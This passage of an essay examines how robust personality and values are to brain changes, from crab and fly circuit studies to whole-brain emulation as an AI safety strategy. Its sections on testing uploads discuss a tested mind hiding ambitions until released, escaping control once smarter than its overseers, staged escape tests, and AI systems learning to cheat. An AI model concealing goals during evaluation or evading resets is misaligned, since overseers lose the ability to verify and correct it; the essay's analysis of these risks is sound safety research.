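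An animal's history can also change the temperature at which its ganglia crash. In the winter of 2011–12, the sea where the researchers' crabs lived was 6 to 8°C warmer than usual. The ganglia of these crabs had a normal rhythm at low temperatures but didn't crash until about 36°C, much higher than in earlier years. Marder and colleagues show data from only four of these animals, but the ganglia of crabs kept in warm water in the laboratory for three to four weeks also crashed at higher temperatures than usual.

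Experiments with acidity gave a similar result. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, tested 15 stomach ganglia and 15 heart ganglia. Both rhythms generally held up from pH 6.1 to 8.8, roughly a 500-fold range in hydrogen ion concentration. Outside that range, responses differed between animals and between the two circuits, even though the circuits express almost exactly the same ion channel genes. At pH 5.5, 14 of the 15 stomach ganglia stopped firing, but only six of the 15 heart ganglia became less rhythmic. In strongly alkaline conditions, the heart ganglia were more fragile. A single robustness score would therefore mean little for a crab's nervous system, as it would for a person's character.

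A circuit that survives each of two stresses alone may still fail when they are combined. In *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024) warmed ganglia in normal, acidic and alkaline conditions. The rhythms were similar across conditions until they were close to breaking down, but they broke down at lower temperatures when the pH was extreme. One possible reason comes from *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, in which Alonso and Marder (2020) built models that kept their rhythm as the temperature changed. The currents responsible for the rhythm gradually shifted as the models warmed, so a circuit's output can stay steady while the way the circuit produces it changes.

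### A fly brain built from its wiring

The pyloric models have three neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400, almost the whole central brain of an adult fruit fly. They used a connectome with about 50 million synapses and one of the simplest models of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron has a voltage, v, and a total input from other neurons, g, which follow two equations:

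dv/dt = (g − (v − rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

In the first equation, the input raises or lowers the voltage, while a leak pulls it back towards its resting value of −52 millivolts (mV). In the second, the input fades within a few milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and resets to −52 mV. After a delay of 1.8 ms, the spike adds to the input of every neuron that the firing neuron connects to. The amount added is 0.275 mV times the number of synapses between the two neurons, and it is negative if the firing neuron is inhibitory.

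By these equations, one spike arriving through 100 synapses raises the voltage by at most about 4.3 mV. That is less than the 7 mV needed to fire, but two such spikes arriving together are enough. The researchers took the threshold, leak and delay from earlier work and used the same values for every neuron. They fitted only the 0.275 mV.

The researchers first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

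The researchers then tested the model's predictions in live flies using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. They activated 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model had predicted that 11 of them would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, four did cause extension. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 87%. The model identified ten of the 14 types that worked, with only one false positive, which is more informative than its overall accuracy.

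Some of the other results were harder to guess. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model correctly predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, one group of touch-sensitive neurons connects to a target through 103 synapses, and another group connects to the same target through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the target. Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test agreed with experiments, or 84% excluding the 106 from the optogenetic screen.

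The model did badly with inhibitory neurons, because every neuron in it is silent until something excites it, and inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. It also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, which probably communicates through neuropeptides, small molecules that act as neuromodulators. The model leaves these out, along with internal states such as hunger. Dopamine drugs and SSRIs seem to change people's behaviour through neuromodulators, so the model omits much of what matters most for human character.

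### Virtual bodies and video games

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems, in which Shiu owns equity, announced that it had connected a fly brain model to a virtual body in a physics simulator and produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company had published its brain model, which was based on Shiu's, but not the part that linked it to the body. The link was the new part, and unless outsiders can inspect it, they can't tell how much of the fly's movement comes from the connectome and how much from the code that translates between brain and body.

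Whether such a model is an emulation depends on the definition. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, including Shiu, 2025) says that a simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. It gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make one up, while an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. By this standard, walking convincingly doesn't make a virtual fly an emulation, because a programmer can make one walk without using a connectome.

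In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, made with HHMI Janelia and others. It is the largest brain map so far. Besides the brain, it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body. With it, researchers can drive a virtual body through the fly's own motor pathways instead of inventing a substitute.

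Hobbyists soon posted videos of virtual flies playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code he could find and concluded that most of the demonstrations did not show a complete path from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself until it performed the task. Such a program can learn the game with almost any network underneath it, so the fly's wiring may contribute nothing. The shuffling test that Shiu's team used would show whether the wiring contributes.

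Mineault also points out that even a complete connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of each synapse, or the electrical properties of the neurons. Modellers have to guess these, borrow them from other studies, or fit them to data. Fitting is difficult because many different settings will reproduce the same recordings, a problem called degeneracy. A model that matches a fly perfectly under ordinary conditions may still have the wrong settings, and, as with the crabs, this may show only under stress.

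### Forward dynamics and update rules

Shiu's equations describe forward dynamics, or how neurons respond to inputs from moment to moment, given their present state. They contain no update rules, which describe how activity and chemistry change neurons and synapses over hours to years. In the model, the strength of a connection is always the synapse count times 0.275 mV. A real fly would learn to avoid a smell repeatedly paired with an electric shock, but even a thousand pairings would leave every synapse in the model unchanged.

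A small error in an update rule can be almost undetectable at first but have a large effect after many updates. Suppose that each time a smell is paired with a shock, the synapses that attract a fly to the smell weaken by 1%, but in a faulty copy of the fly they weaken by 2%. After one pairing, the synapses have 99% of their original strength in the fly and 98% in the copy, and no test of behaviour is likely to tell the two apart. After 100 pairings, they have 37% in the fly and 13% in the copy.

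Update rules can also repair damage. In *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness*, researchers cut off the neuromodulators that normally reach the crab's stomach ganglion. Within about 24 hours, the circuit's activity returned to nearly normal without them. A model with only forward dynamics would predict permanent damage. The crabs' adjustment to a warm winter must also involve slow changes of this kind, since their rhythm at low temperatures looked normal.

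Nobody fully understands how a circuit recovers its rhythm. Perhaps each neuron adjusts its ion channels to keep its own activity at a preferred level, and this restores the rhythm. Prinz and colleagues asked in 2004 whether such local rules could be enough, and *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* examines this question in new model circuits. These circuits produced similar rhythms even though seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range. A circuit may therefore recover with different parameter values than it had before, and then respond differently to the next stress.

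Most large models have fixed synapses, so they can't show how a simulated animal's character would develop. They can show whether a change alters the animal's current behavior, but not whether the animal will grow bolder over the next month or return to its old habits. The usual minimum standard for an emulation doesn't include learning. The web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires a minimal emulation to include nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring and different cell types, and to run at the speed of neuronal firing. A model of a person could meet those requirements without being able to form new memories.

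### Worm, fly, mouse and human

The table summarizes the state of the field for four species, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from the fly map published in September 2026.

| | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Most neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete or nearly complete maps | About half | A simulated body that crawls towards a chemical |
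| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole female brain; whole male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands | Whole-brain models that predict feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Detailed models of pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples in hospital patients | Human-scale networks of simplified neurons, without a map of the synapses |

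Researchers have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system since 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the worm. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm (2024), includes 136 of the 300 neurons and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards a chemical. Its developers had good measurements for only five representative neurons. They chose the synapse strengths by searching for values that reproduced recorded activity, so degeneracy is a problem here too.

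Wiring also explains less of the worm's brain activity than researchers once hoped. In one experiment, researchers stimulated individual neurons and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the connectome, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes them. Even genetically identical worms of the same age can differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections. Some of that variation may be harmless degeneracy and some may make worms behave differently from each other, but nobody knows how much of each.

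Another approach is to leave out the biology and train an artificial neural network to predict the worm's brain activity. Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with recordings from 284 worms, and their predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting nine times as many time steps, the full length of their test, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Character involves behavior over years, so this method is far from predicting it, even for an animal with 300 neurons.

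Eon said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. At the time of the 2025 report, the largest mapping projects under way aimed to map 10 mm³, or 2% to 3% of a mouse brain. To meet its deadline, Eon would need mapping to become much faster, or would have to fill in most of the connections by statistical guesswork. The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen quickly, from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, tracing a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would still cost $7 billion, and mammalian neurons are harder to proofread because they are larger and more complex.

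Computing power is less of an obstacle than data. The web edition of the report estimates that a mouse-scale model needs one to two terabytes of memory and a human-scale model one to three petabytes. Recording the activity of every neuron in a mammalian brain may remain impossible for a long time, because light and electrodes can reach only part of the tissue at once. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and using that relationship to infer the unmeasured properties of larger brains. They also propose a scale for how fully a model represents personality, from no traits to a complete profile, but they don't address whether an emulation would preserve a particular individual's personality.

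### From rhythms to values

Human brains probably have hidden differences too. Two people with identical Big Five scores may have brains that produce those scores in different ways, so the same drug could affect them differently. This might help explain why only about half of Parkinson's patients on dopamine agonists developed compulsions within five years. The crab experiments show that two nervous systems can respond alike to every mild test and still fail differently under a severe one. The patients also differed in their doses and histories, though, so the experiments can't establish that hidden differences explain their outcomes.

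The experiments on heat and acidity also suggest that small changes that are safe separately may not be safe together. A person might keep their character after a minor stroke, or on a new drug, but lose it after both. Clinical studies usually examine one cause at a time and exclude patients with several, so they would tend to miss such cases.

The crab's tolerance for changes in its synapses may not carry over so well to people. Evolution has shaped the pyloric circuit to produce one rhythm reliably, and the crab doesn't have to learn it. Mineault points out that wiring determines function in the fly, while learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. If people's values depend on what they have learned, and that learning is stored largely in the strength of their synapses, random changes to synapses could damage a person's values far more than they damage the crab's rhythm.

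Matching a rhythm is also a much coarser test than matching values. In the study by Prinz and colleagues, about four million circuits fired in the right order, but only one in nine also passed the 15-measure test. A test of someone's values would need to be even stricter, because it would have to cover rare situations, such as whether they keep a promise when doing so requires a great sacrifice. Many differently built brains may well pass, since different people share values, but no experiment on a crab or a fly can show what proportion of changes to one person's brain would leave that person's values intact.

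The acceptable error rate also differs between simulating a fly and copying a person. In fly research, a model that correctly predicts the results of nine in ten feeding experiments is a success. If a copy of a judge decided one case in ten differently from the original, it might have different values, or the disagreement might only reflect the judge's own inconsistency. To find out, researchers would have to give the judge the same cases again some weeks later and check whether the copy disagreed with her more often than she disagreed with her earlier decisions.

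## Uploading as a route to safe AI

The case for uploading as a safety measure is that a copy of a decent person would start with that person's values, so nobody would have to work out how to put good values into a machine. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report on a meeting of about thirty researchers near Oxford, describes an upload as human-aligned software simply because it is based on a human brain. The argument holds only if the values survive both the copying and whatever anyone does to the copy afterwards.

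The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses this route at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) summarises three reasons he gives why it might be safer than other routes to human-level AI. First, we have long experience of people, so we could reason about uploads much as we reason about each other. Second, uploads would inherit human motives. Third, scanning would require so much investment that we would see uploads coming. The paper finds flaws in all three. We may not be able to follow a mind that runs much faster than ours, human motives include aggression and a hunger for power, and crude early emulations might speed up work on better ones. But it adds that uploading only has to be safer than the alternatives.

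There are at least four proposals for using uploads, and they need very different degrees of robustness.

### Copying trusted people

The simplest proposal is to scan a few people with good judgement, make many copies, and have the copies do safety research or supervise AI systems. Nobody would deliberately alter the copies, so their values would have to survive only errors in the scan and the simulation, and the strange experience of living as software.

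How accurate a copy must be depends on how long it runs. Operators could restore each copy to a saved state every week, an option Carl Shulman discussed in a 2010 paper on emulations. A copy that runs for only a week needs accurate forward dynamics but could get by with poor update rules, because it has little time to learn. But research takes months of learning, and a copy that is reset every week would lose what it had learned and have to start again from notes left by earlier runs.

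A hundred copies of one person would also share any fault in the scan. If the process had slightly weakened the person's concern for strangers, all hundred would have the same flaw, and a vote among them would not correct it. Voting corrects errors only when the voters make different ones, so a project would need copies of several people, preferably made by several methods.

The cost of hardware might keep the number of copies small in any case. The *State of Brain Emulation* report estimates that one upload would need one to three petabytes of memory. That would fill 12,500 to 37,500 H100s, widely used AI chips that hold 80 gigabytes each. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, running one upload would cost $25,000 to $75,000 an hour. Better chips and simpler models would cut the cost, but it would have to fall a long way before running a copy was cheaper than employing the person it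 came from.

### Augmenting an upload

Augmentation, which would raise an upload's abilities until it was superintelligent, requires personality to be far more robust. Every step would deliberately change the brain, and the result would be well outside anything neurologists have seen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that evolution didn't design the brain to be upgraded. He compared upgrading it to enlarging a living bird by stages until it is as big and fast as a Boeing 747, without killing it or making it miserable along the way. Building a 747 from scratch is hard, he wrote, but enlarging the bird is harder.

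More encouragingly, intelligence has almost no correlation with agreeableness or conscientiousness across the population, so a brain can evidently be much cleverer than average without being less kind or dependable. But clever people developed that way from conception, and their values developed alongside their abilities. Making an adult brain cleverer is a different kind of change, and the human range of intelligence stops well short of superintelligence.

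### Adjusting an upload with digital drugs

Bostrom also describes "emulation modulation", which means adjusting an upload's motives with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. An operator could do this more selectively than a doctor can with drugs. Pramipexole reaches every dopamine receptor it can bind to, whereas a programmer could change the response of only one type of receptor in the ventral striatum. Bostrom leaves open whether this could set an upload's values precisely enough to keep it safe as others made it more intelligent.

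Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, doubted that virtual drugs could adjust an uploaded mind's values precisely enough. Researchers studying other ways to give an AI values worry about subtle errors that would show up only in unusual situations, and drugs seem far too blunt to address those. She found it hard to imagine a drug that would move someone from wanting a flawed version of human happiness to wanting a truer one. If researchers knew enough to design such a drug, she argued, they would probably know enough about values to specify them directly, and the problem would be mostly solved.

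The drug trials support her view. Citalopram seemed to raise people's aversion to harm in general, and the evidence that levodopa made them more selfish was weak. No drug is known to add a particular commitment, such as keeping promises to people who can't enforce them. A programmer could control receptors more finely than a drug can, but that wouldn't help much unless the programmer knew which receptors, in which cells, support that commitment. The commitment may not depend on any one group of receptors.

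Blunt tools can still be useful. If an upload became anxious or manic, a small adjustment might return it to its usual state, as adjusting the current did for some patients with deep brain stimulation. Using the digital drug as medicine in this way is more modest than using it to load values, because it assumes the upload's values are already acceptable.

### Using an upload as a reference for values

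In the fourth proposal, the upload does no work at all and serves to define what an AI should aim for. The best-known version comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who published it in 2012. *Superintelligence 21*, a guide to one part of Bostrom's book, summarises it. In outline, it works like this:

1. Researchers collect detailed data about a real person.
2. They define a virtual person as the simplest mathematical system that would produce those data.
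3. They define the AI's goal as whatever values that virtual person would report, given enormous computing power and the ability to make virtual copies of himself.
4. The AI acts on its best estimate of what the report would say, and keeps trying to improve the estimate.

Nobody has to run the upload, just as a mathematician can prove something about a number without writing out all its digits. Christiano later said that newer ideas had mostly replaced the step of modelling a person from data. In one of them, an AI estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it for a long time, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

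This proposal needs no augmentation, but the virtual person might deliberate for the equivalent of thousands of years. Small errors in the update rules could accumulate over that time, though real people might also reach odd conclusions after thinking for so long. On the other hand, the proposal depends on what the person would endorse and hardly at all on self-control. The schoolteacher with the tumour and EVR both still knew right from wrong, so either might have been a tolerable reference for values, despite being a disastrous choice to supervise AI systems. A patient with frontotemporal dementia who no longer cares about his family would be unsuitable for both roles.

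### Robust to what animals meet

A 2015 blog post, *Human Minds are Fragile*, challenges all of these proposals by arguing that very small physical changes can transform a person's morals. Several of its examples are overstated. It claims that magnetic tampering with the amygdala could turn someone into a would-be serial killer. Standard magnetic stimulation doesn't reach that deep, and SM, a patient who lost both amygdalae to a rare disease, became almost fearless without becoming violent. The post also claims that removing part of the vmPFC makes people shockingly utilitarian, but Koenigs's patients still rejected cruelty for selfish ends. One commenter agreed that damage to some networks can have extreme effects, and pointed out that doctors are still bad at predicting what a given lesion will do to a given person.

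The author made a better argument a week later. Brains have a reputation for robustness because they cope with ageing, small bleeds and unfamiliar surroundings. Animals faced these problems for millions of years, so brains evolved to handle them. No animal ever had every receptor of one type altered at once, or gained a million extra neurons overnight, so brains had no chance to evolve protection against such changes. These changes would be easy to make in software, and someone could wreck an upload's values by accident.

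Dopamine agonists fit this argument well. Our ancestors never took these drugs, and about half of the Parkinson's patients who took them developed a compulsion within five years. Other cases don't fit, because people have come through changes that none of our ancestors survived, such as losing a hemisphere or being cooled until their EEG went flat. The crab's stomach rhythm also tolerated a far wider range of acidity than normally occurs in crab blood. Defences that evolved against ordinary disturbances apparently also work against some that no animal had ever met.

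The argument gives us a reason not to count on robustness, but it doesn't show that personality isn't robust. Whether a change is novel seems to matter less than whether it removes a part that has a backup, as hemispherectomy does, or alters a signal that many circuits share, as an agonist does. Most ways of making an upload cleverer, such as faster learning or a larger cortex, would be more like giving an agonist.

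### Drifting as if on medication

A more recent argument concerns unintended errors. If an emulation got the forward dynamics right but the update rules slightly wrong, it would talk and reason like the original on the first day. Over months, it would learn and react to setbacks differently, much as a person might after long use of a psychiatric drug. Proponents cite evidence that update rules are sensitive to small molecular changes: SSRIs alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines and lack of sleep impair memory, and a tiny variation in the gene for the enzyme COMT affects how people think.

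The COMT evidence has not held up. COMT is an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and a common variant differs from the usual form by a single amino acid. In 2001 Michael Egan and colleagues reported that people with the slower version made fewer errors on a card-sorting test that involves changing rules. Jennifer Barnett and colleagues pooled the published studies in 2008 and concluded that the variant had little if any association with cognition. The only significant effect was on IQ, at 0.06 SD, or less than one point. This result counts in favour of robustness, because the variant changes the enzyme's activity in the prefrontal cortex by roughly a third but hardly affects thinking. However, carriers have had the variant since conception, so their brains may have compensated as they grew.

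The evidence on sleep is sound, but the effects are smaller than the argument implies. In 2021 Chloe Newbury and colleagues combined five decades of experiments and found that losing sleep after learning lowered later memory by about 0.28 standard deviations, while losing sleep beforehand lowered it by about 0.62. Benzodiazepines interfere with new memories by strengthening inhibition between neurons from moment to moment, which is a change in forward dynamics. Such a change can therefore spoil learning even when the update rules are intact.

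SSRIs are also a poor example. Citalopram affected people's choices within hours, too soon for much rewiring of the brain, and escitalopram had no clear effect on healthy volunteers' neuroticism. Dopamine agonists would have been a better example, since they seem to alter learning. "Like a person on long-term medication" could therefore mean anything from a change relatives wouldn't notice to a gambling habit that loses someone their house.

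The argument also relies on the fact that people who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak, but this doesn't show that forward dynamics are comparatively robust. A patient with one hemisphere has fewer neurons, but each remaining neuron responds to its inputs as it did before. An emulation with slightly wrong forward dynamics would have the error in every neuron. The simulated crab circuits were more sensitive to changes in their ion channels than in their synapses.

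The conclusion is plausible, though the support for it is weak. Errors in an update rule compound, and nobody has measured the human brain's update rules over weeks or months. Mineault and colleagues say that an accurate whole-brain model will probably need the rules of long-term plasticity and the effects of neuromodulators. Doctors also prescribe only drugs that most people tolerate, but an arbitrary simulation error has not been screened this way. It could push an emulation into a state that no living brain can reach, where experience with drugs would be no guide.

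### Pinning a person down by their behaviour

Christiano argued in the comments on *Human Minds are Fragile* that fragility should make a person easier to specify, because if a small error in a simulated person changes its behavior, observers can quickly rule out the wrong models. A computer will crash if you flip random bits in its memory, but that doesn't make a working computer hard to predict unless you expect someone to flip the bits.

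Suppose a model of a woman disagrees with her in one decision out of every 100. The chance that it matches her in 300 decisions in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a few hundred observations would probably expose it. If it disagrees in only one decision out of 10,000, it has a 97% chance of matching her in all 300. Observation therefore eliminates models that are wrong about ordinary life but leaves many that are wrong about rare situations, just as the differences between the crab ganglia did not show under mild warming.

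This reply defends the fourth proposal well, provided the virtual person deliberates in conditions similar to those in which researchers observed the real one. It does little to support augmentation, because augmenting an upload means deliberately changing the simulated brain. We can't learn from data about the original woman what she would be like with twice as many neurons in her frontal lobes.

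Christiano also thought that nobody should try to write values down, either in words or by defining a mind. He preferred an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", which the AI would follow by asking them when the time comes. A slightly wrong model of people would then do less damage, because people's answers could correct it.

### Tests, backups and resets

A patient has only one brain, so doctors can't try several treatments on it from the same starting point. An operator could save an upload before changing it, test a thousand versions of the change on separate copies, and return to the saved version if they all turned out badly. Bostrom suggests enhancing a small group of uploads first, while a larger, unenhanced group monitors them and can have the change reversed.

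Resets would also make measurement much more precise. On a personality scale with an SD of 10 points and a reliability of 0.80, a patient's score has to change by 12.4 points before the change exceeds measurement error. An operator could give an upload the same test 100 times before and 100 times after a change, restoring the saved state each time so that the upload never remembered a previous attempt. This would lower the threshold to 1.2 points if the errors were independent, but they would not be completely independent, because an upload that misunderstands a question will tend to misunderstand it every time. A simulation restored to exactly the same state with the same inputs may also repeat its answers, so the operator would have to vary the setting.

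Tests of an upload are less convincing when it has a reason to pass them. A person who knows they are in a laboratory can hide an ambition until they leave, and an enhanced person can hide it better. The tests would have to deceive the upload into believing that its choices had real consequences. Reversing changes by restoring a backup also depends on who is in charge. Once an upload is much cleverer than the people who hold the backup, they may not notice that they need to restore it, or may not be able to.

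The other problem is that testing and modifying an upload could harm it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company stages fake escapes to see whether she will copy herself or attack her enemies. When she makes an undesirable choice, engineers erase her memory, adjust her parameters and test her again. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals remain stable. Before customers first use her, she has lived through more than ten million subjective years of this.

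Emma is a thought experiment, and Bradley and Saad stress that they aren't predicting how a typical emulation would be treated. But each step in her story uses a technique that strengthens the case for testing and backups. They list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and the deletion of many earlier Emmas. Consent only partly addresses these concerns. A volunteer might agree beforehand to have copies tested, but if an edited copy says it is content, the edits may be the reason it says so. The hundred-fold questionnaire is mild by comparison, but it still means running an emulated person for an afternoon and then erasing that afternoon, 200 times over.

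### How small changes add up

Augmentation would probably take many steps, each of which might look harmless. Suppose a project enhances a large group of uploads, and their honesty scores after each step correlate at 0.98 with their scores before it. By the formula for individual change, the typical shift per step would be √(2 × 0.02), or 0.2 SD. After 50 steps, the correlation with the original scores would be 0.98^50, or about 0.36.

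That matters most for people chosen because they were unusually trustworthy. Someone who began 2 SD above the group's average for honesty would be expected to end up only 0.73 SD above it. Individual results would vary widely, and about one in five such people would end up below average.

The calculation assumes that each step's disturbance is independent of the earlier ones and of where the upload started, that nothing pulls an upload back towards its original character, and that the spread of scores stays the same. The second assumption is doubtful for ordinary people. In 2005 Chris Fraley and Brent Roberts found that correlations between people's earlier and later personality scores level off over the years instead of continuing to shrink towards zero. If 60% of the variation in honesty came from something the enhancements didn't affect, the same correlation of 0.98 after the first step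 would leave about 0.63 after 50. But a large enough enhancement might change whatever keeps a person's character stable, in which case the lower figure would be too optimistic.

The average can move as well. Let each step shift one upload by 0.1 SD, with nothing to correct it:

- If each shift is equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, the squares add. After 100 steps, the typical total is 0.1 × √100, or 1 SD.
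- If every shift goes the same way, the total is 100 × 0.1, or 10 SD, which is outside the human range altogether.
- If 55 steps in every 100 go one way and 45 the other, the net shift is 1 SD after 100 steps, about the same as the random scatter. After 1,000 steps it is 10 SD, and the scatter is only about 3.

A small bias therefore matters more the longer the process runs, and there is reason to expect one. The project will keep the versions that perform best, and these may be slightly more driven or slightly less scrupulous than the rest. If the project compares each version only with the one before, a shift of 0.1 SD will look acceptable every time. Comparing each version with the original would reveal a steady drift after about a dozen steps, even with an ordinary questionnaire.

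The upload might notice the drift and object to it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he doesn't want people to be killed. But Gandhi would need to know what the pill did in order to refuse it for that reason. He might well accept one that improved his memory and, as an unnoticed side effect, made him a little less bothered by violence, and the slightly altered Gandhi would then decide whether to take the next pill. Patients with vmPFC damage or frontotemporal dementia are often unaware that they have changed, so an upload's assurance that it feels the same would be weak evidence that it is the same.

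### A known start against an unknown one

The best remaining argument for uploading is that even a drifting upload starts from a kind of mind we have lived with throughout history, whereas an AI built from scratch could have almost any goals. Mineault and colleagues make this comparison but don't treat people as a safe model in every respect. They point out that humans wage war and favour their own group, and that even a copy of an exemplary person might turn out differently in new circumstances, as identical twins do. They recommend copying selected features of the brain, such as the capacity for cooperation, rather than a whole person.

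Starting from a human mind helps less with safety the further the upload has moved from the original person. It helps a great deal with an unaltered copy that runs for a week, because the copy resembles someone whose friends have known them for decades. After a hundred enhancements, we may be able to infer little about the upload from our experience of people. Few people have ever held the sort of power such a mind would have, and the record of those who came closest is not reassuring.

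The alternative is also better understood than it was in 2014. Today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers can inspect their internal workings, retrain them and test them in bulk with fewer of the ethical concerns that Emma's case raises, although some of these systems may deserve moral consideration too. These methods are unreliable, and AI systems do learn to cheat. The comparison is now between two imperfectly understood kinds of mind, and anyone who prefers the upload has to show that its human origin outweighs the extra difficulty of studying and correcting it.

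### Arriving too late

In 2023, Foresight Institute said the strategy would make sense only if advanced AI was not coming very soon, a concerted effort could speed up uploading substantially, and that effort would not create new dangers. The first condition looks doubtful in December 2026. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of AI research, while nobody has emulated even a worm.

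AI could also speed up uploading by tracing neurons in brain images or designing experiments, but someone would still have to preserve a brain, slice or expand it, and image all of it. They would first have to do the same with mice to find out whether the scans captured enough. This physical work would probably take a year or more even with excellent AI, and by then the most dangerous period might be over.

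A delay in uploading would affect some proposals more than others. Copies of trusted people would arrive after the AI systems they were supposed to help make safe. Augmentation, along with the digital drugs meant to steer it, would also need everyone else to stop improving ordinary AI while a slower and more expensive method caught up. Bradley and Saad include such a pause in their story, in which AI disasters in the 2030s lead governments to ban more advanced systems and Emma appears around 2080. Using a person as a reference for an AI's values would be affected least, because the AI could reason about the definition without an upload ever running, and the version based on an overseer's approval can use living people.

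A rushed team would also be tempted to use machine learning to fill in whatever the scan missed, training the model until it behaved sensibly. This training would find rules that produce sensible behavior, but they may differ from the rules the person's brain used. The more of the upload that came from training, the less reason we would have to expect it to inherit anyone's values.

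## Experiments and models that would predict how a modified mind changes

Researchers could start finding out which changes leave a person's values in place long before anyone can emulate a person. The table lists five kinds of study, from one that hospitals could begin now to one that needs a working emulation.

| Study | What researchers change and measure | Result for robustness | Result against | Feasibility |
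|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after treatment | Surgery, DBS or a new drug; traits, values, informant reports, real choices | Average shift under 0.2 SD, and no more spread than in untreated patients | A larger average shift, or more drastic changes than in untreated patients | Feasible now |
| Individual flies | A serotonin drug; each fly's habits, then its wiring | Flies keep their ranking on the drug | The drug reshuffles them | Behaviour and drug tests exist; mapping many whole brains costs too much |
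| Sensitivity maps | Each setting of a simulated circuit, alone and in combination; the circuit's behaviour | Only a few combinations matter | Many small changes add up to altered behaviour | Done for small circuits |
| Update rules | Stimulation and chemistry of neurons in a dish; how their synapses change | Small errors fade | Small errors compound | Pilot feasible now; full study may cost billions |
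| Copy against original | First nothing, then one planned modification; choices and test scores | The copy differs from the original no more than he differs from himself | It differs more, or always in the same direction | Needs an emulation |

### Patients before and after treatment

Hospitals usually know weeks in advance who will have epilepsy surgery, have a tumour removed, have electrodes implanted or start a dopamine agonist. Each patient could fill in a Big Five questionnaire and a values survey, name two informants and make some choices with real money. Doing this twice before treatment, a few weeks apart, would show how much each person's scores vary without it. Researchers would then repeat the measures three months, one year and three years after treatment starts, with a mood scale each time.

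The right comparison group depends on the treatment. For epilepsy surgery, it could be people on the waiting list. For DBS, surgeons could implant stimulators in everyone but wait three months to switch on half of them. Michael Okun and colleagues delayed stimulation in this way for some of the 136 Parkinson's patients in a 2012 trial. The delay separates the effect of the current from the effect of the operation. Patients whose doctors think levodopa and a dopamine agonist would suit them equally well could be randomly assigned to one or the other. Many people with brain tumours can't safely delay treatment, so the best available comparison may be patients with similar tumours elsewhere in the brain.

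How many patients would this take? Suppose scores before and after correlate at 0.8 in people who haven't had the treatment.

1. Individual changes then have a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or 0.63 SD.
2. To detect an average shift of 0.2 SD, researchers need ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.63 / 0.2)² patients, which is about 80. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size.
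3. To show that any average shift is smaller than 0.2 SD, they need ((1.645 + 1.28) × 0.63 / 0.2)², or about 86. They have to rule out a rise and a fall of that size separately, and the calculation assumes that the true shift is zero.

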